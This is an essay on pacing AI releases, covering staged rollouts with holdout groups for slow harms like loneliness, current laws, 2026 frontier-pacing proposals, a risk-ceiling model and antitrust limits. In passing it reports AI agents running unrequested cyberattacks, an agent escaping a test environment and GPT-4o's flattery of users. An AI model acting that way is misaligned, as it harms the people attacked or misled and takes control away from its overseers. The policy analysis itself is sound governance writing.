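In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Belrose reasoned that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers need to observe how a model behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in Belrose's view, achieved little with their mostly theoretical work.

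Belrose also warned that when a pause ended, developers could make a sudden jump to much stronger models, with little time to correct mistakes. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, and at the pace of the preceding years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a decade. Work might also continue in secret or in countries with weaker rules.

The argument for deploying in order to learn is strong for faults that appear quickly. Wide use exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. But deployment produces mostly fast signals, and more frequent releases can make it harder to interpret late ones, such as evidence of loneliness or lost skill.

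Belrose's argument is also a better case for letting researchers study strong models than for releasing them to everyone. A laboratory can train a model, let outside researchers test it and give it to 64,000 people without offering it to 500 million. The pause Belrose opposed would have stopped training, whereas a company that holds back a product update for six months can keep experimenting. Some faults, however, including harms to a whole school or profession, will appear only in wide use.

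Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have "not caused significant harm" and people have learned a great deal from them. The lack of significant harm is good evidence about harms that appear within three years, but the formula for the legacy of the past implies that it is weak evidence about harms that take ten years.

Belrose's warning about the end of a pause applies at any scale, including to recent proposals to pace the development of frontier AI. Suppose the homework company stops releasing updates for a year but keeps developing them, and then releases all 52 at once. Pupils would get a year's worth of unverified change in one day. Waiting makes the helper safer only if the company uses the year to check the version pupils already have, and then updates it in small steps.

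## Writing a release policy that keeps to the pace

A release policy sets out in advance what to measure and what result would be bad enough to cancel the update. Without those decisions, a year of waiting is wasted. By the time the homework company's exam results arrive, its staff will have built a year of work on the new version and will find it easy to blame a bad result on a weak class.

### The procedure

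For each substantial change, the company would:

1. List the harms the change could plausibly cause, how long each would take to appear, and whether people would recover.
2. Set a tolerance for each harm. If people would recover, this can be an average loss. If they wouldn't, it should be a cap on the number of people exposed.
3. Save an exact copy of the current version and practice restoring it.
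4. Write down which results will stop the rollout, which will reverse it, who will decide and on what date.
5. Give the change to a small random group and keep an equally large group on the old version.
6. Leave the change as it is until the harm that limits the pace has had time to appear.
7. If the results are good enough, expand in steps, and keep a holdout group on the old version.

The saved copy remains the reference policy until a new version has passed its late checks.

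### A schedule for one chatbot change

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and its maker wants it to remember personal conversations and bring them up later. People who try this for a day love it. The company suspects that after about six months they will see less of their friends and feel lonelier. It lists three harms:

| Possible harm | Time to appear | Would people recover? | Tolerance |
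|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals one user's memories to another | Hours to days | No | None |
| It encourages delusions or self-harm | Days to weeks | Not always | At most 10,000 people exposed before the first late results |
| Users become lonelier | About 6 months | Probably | An average rise of 0.05 standard deviations |

The policy allows only a small rise in loneliness because even a small average rise can mean that a minority is badly affected. Detecting a rise of 0.05 requires 6,400 people per group, so the company recruits 10,000 per group in case a third drop out.

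| Week | What the company does | What would stop or reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | Saves the old version, publishes its stopping rules, surveys 20,000 volunteers and assigns them at random | A failed rehearsal of restoring the old version |
| 0 | Gives the memory to 1,000 people | One leaked memory, or one confirmed case of encouraging self-harm |
| 2 | Gives it to the other 9,000 in the new group | The same |
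| 6 and 14 | Repeats the survey | A clear rise in loneliness. Good results do not shorten the hold |
| 28 | Surveys everyone again, when the last to join have had 26 weeks of use | |
| 32 | Decides, on the date it announced | A result that fails the test below |
| 32 to 40 | Expands to 10% of users, then half, then everyone outside the holdout group | The quick triggers from week 0 |
| 40 to 104 | Keeps the 10,000 people in the holdout group on the old version | A gap that opens later between the two groups |

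In week 32 the company calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rise in loneliness and expands the release only if the whole interval lies below 0.05. A harmless change would pass about four times in five, and one that raised loneliness by exactly 0.05 would pass about one time in forty. If the whole interval lies above zero, the company restores the old version. Any other result is inconclusive, and the company must either run a larger test or drop the change.

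The main drawback is that even a good change reaches most users 32 to 40 weeks late. But if the company had released it to everybody at once, it would have exposed a thousand times as many people and had no comparison group. The first 10,000 users also stay at least 30 weeks ahead of everyone else, so a harm that takes a year to develop should appear in them months before it would appear in most users.

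The test has gaps. People who volunteer for surveys may be less attached to the chatbot than others. And 10,000 people scattered among ten million will rarely be friends with each other, so the test can't show what happens when a whole circle of friends gets the memory.

The company should combine its changes into one candidate and hold that candidate for the full latency, rather than rely on testing many changes at once in separate groups, because each change in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had looked beneficial by itself. With a latency of 32 weeks, the company could make a major release about every seven months, compared with about every ten weeks in GPT-4o's first year.

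### Urgent fixes

A hold that blocked all repairs would be dangerous. The company should always be able to go back to the saved copy without waiting, since it has already checked that version. A new fix can skip the hold if it repairs a fault that is hurting people now and changes nothing else. The company should give the fix to both groups at the same time, so that the memory remains the only difference between them.

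To keep staff from labeling ordinary updates urgent, the policy should make each urgent fix expire after 30 days unless the company has tested it properly, and should count each one towards the total change since the saved copy. If a fix alters the memory itself in a way that could affect loneliness, the six months start again.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Unless there is immediate danger, a company should warn people before withdrawing a chatbot they have become attached to.

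### What companies check now

AI companies already test models and release them in stages, but they mostly check for faults that appear quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the gravest dangers, excludes most slow harms by design. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. That excludes, for example, loneliness that builds up over six months of using a model and fades after people stop.

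In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before each release. This is an improvement, since a test can reveal replies that encourage people to depend on the chatbot. But the test scores replies, so it is a surrogate for what happens to users, and somebody would have to compare its scores with how users are doing months later.

### What the laws require

Three laws set duties that continue after a release.

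| Duty | In force | Deadline for reports | Could it detect a harm that builds up slowly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale (Article 72) | December 2027 for most high-risk systems, August 2028 for those built into regulated products | None; monitoring is continuous | Yes, if the company chooses to measure it |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents (Article 73) | The same dates | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Only after someone links it to the system |
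| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is the most promising provision, because it requires companies to collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its life. But it does not require a comparison group, so a company could probably comply by tracking error rates. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would probably include a homework helper that evaluates what pupils have learned, but usually not a general chatbot.

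Reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. When the harm is a user growing lonelier over six months, the company learns of it only after noticing the harm, finding enough cases and establishing a probable cause. A 72-hour deadline therefore shortens only the last of the four parts of detection latency, the time taken to report.

The two state laws are aimed at disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes a slight increase in loneliness across a million people, because that is not a single incident. Both laws also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company could include slow harms in its framework, but neither law requires it to.

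Lawsuits can address slow harms of any kind, as Meta's settlement over children's use of social media showed, but usually only years later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with new AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough.

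### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies proposed slowing down, though they were worried about a different kind of harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

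Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Nora Belrose had similarly opposed a pause because she thought researchers need capable models to study. The two positions are compatible if researchers can keep studying strong models while companies delay stronger ones.

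In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved over 100 staff to safety work.

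In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicts that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay to one model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

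On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

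They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as tested before its later training. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier. He accepts that publishing them tells competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

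Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published Anthropic's own scores but argued that perplexity doesn't capture what models learn in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity score, yet o1 scores 142.5 on a broader index of ability and GPT-4o scores 127. Companies held to a limit on perplexity would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. Perplexity is a proxy too, and a limit on it would push optimization toward whatever it doesn't measure.

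In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. He estimated that ability rose about half as fast among those with the same perplexity as it did among the most capable ones (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over directly, especially once companies had a reason to work around the cap.

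The AI Futures Project had already set out four options in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give example figures for each:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with computing power reserved for serving customers;
- a minimum share of computing power for customers (70%) and for published safety research (25%);
- a ban on using models for AI research until nine months after their training ends;
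- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

They considered the risk cap the best of these if governments could carry it out well. By November, a colleague, Westover (2026), was arguing against relying on such judgments now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under pressure would probably approve it anyway. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose a 15% cap on the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but don't expect a year to be enough.

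These proposals tie speed to capability, computing power, safeguards or estimated risk. None would delay the chatbot's memory feature because of what it might do to friendships. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to allowing time for late signals, but it restricts only the use of a model to build its successors, so the public could use the model from the first day.

This choice is reasonable for the danger the proposals address. If a company finds that a new version has made 10,000 users lonelier, it can restore the old one, but it could not do that after losing control of a model. The proposals might still help with late harms indirectly. If companies replaced their models less often, researchers could finish a year-long study of a model while it was still in use. Evaluators who work inside a company could also ask to see its holdout results, though nobody has made that part of their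 job.

### A monthly risk ceiling and a deadline

The economist Li Gan tested whether a regulator could promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan models a company that divides its growing computing power between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The danger per month is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*),

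where *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

Slowing down can increase the total risk if running the models is itself dangerous. Suppose a company plans ten upgrades, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and running any of the models adds a 0.5% chance per month. At one upgrade a month, the total risk is about 10% + 5% = 15%. At half that speed, the upgrades still contribute 10%, but the company runs the models for twice as long, so the total is about 20%. Slowing down lowers the risk only if people use the extra ten months to make the models safe enough to bring that total below 15%.

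In Gan's main scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, limits on computing power that delayed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models like the nine-month one, but long enough to delay development by a year, would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come when the models were already dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start would instead lower the risk by 4.7 points, even with no benefit from safety research, because computing power would keep growing and the company would later pass through the dangerous stages faster.

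A hold on product updates protects people only if the company uses the time to check the version already in use.

Gan's main scenario has these inputs:

- Without regulation, it takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.
- No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.
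- The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger 5.8 times. This would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even if all computing power went to safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can have the final model running within 30 months and keep the danger under the ceiling.

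One policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year entirely on safety research and then repeats its original development path. By then it has four times the computing power, so development takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity is at least the assumed level, the smallest loss under a policy that works would be 4.1%.

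The speed, the 75% and the catch-up time are all judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group also judged that outside risk assessment would reduce the 75% to 40%. Gan treated such a regime as a 12-month pause and derived the productivity of safety research from that reduction. Gan says these numbers are not estimates, and cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5% to 10%. The main results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

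Risk also accumulates under a monthly ceiling. A company that stayed at a 1% risk each month would reach 11% in a year. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling by itself would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months, though the simulated policies keep the risk far lower. The model also has no delay between exposure and harm, so it can't be used to decide how to handle a harm that takes six months to appear.

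### Competitors who do not wait

A rival could copy the memory feature and release it while the first company is still in week 10 of its hold. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

Amodei answers that companies can also compete on safety. When recruits tell the employers they turned down that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those employers become more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that attract staff, but a seven-month wait for a feature that users love is harder to make appealing. A law that imposes the same wait on every company, or an adaptive speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, would remove most of the disadvantage within one country. Neither would bind companies abroad, which is why Gan includes a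 deadline.

It also matters who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for slowing it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. If all companies slow down together, the leader can keep its advantage, even if it is sincere. This is a reason to let a public body set the pace, and Amodei does want the government to be able to block dangerous models.

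Any shared rule also needs inspection. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research require audits of how companies use their computers, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines nobody monitors. A hold on a consumer product is easier to check. Any user can see whether a feature has appeared, and an auditor would need the version history, the random assignment and the survey results.

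### Shortened holds and small steps

Pressure to end a hold early grows as it goes on, especially if the first surveys look good. OpenAI overruled its own testers' unease about GPT-4o after a few good results. The best protection is a rule that bad results can end the test at any time but good results can't bring the release forward. Amodei's proposal has this feature, since an agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially. Publishing the decision date also helps, because outsiders can then see when a company moves it.

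A company can also avoid a hold, without breaking any rule, by splitting a large change into small ones. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a series of modest improvements might never trigger it. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay generously assumes that the waiting period would cover every improvement. A policy can address this by comparing each version with the last one whose late effects the company has checked, and requiring a hold once the total difference passes a fixed limit. Someone must still choose how to measure that difference, and a company could look for changes that the measure doesn't capture, so auditors should be free to require a hold even for a change that stays under the limit.

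### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

Competitors who agree to delay their products could violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A safety motive is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. This strictness helps prevent companies from agreeing to delay products that would benefit the public. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

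Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government can avoid the problem by imposing the hold itself, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. Without such a law, a company can still adopt a hold on its own and publish its methods and results. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, also has each company adopt the limits individually. But if companies did so only after assuring each other that they all would, a court might consider that an agreement.
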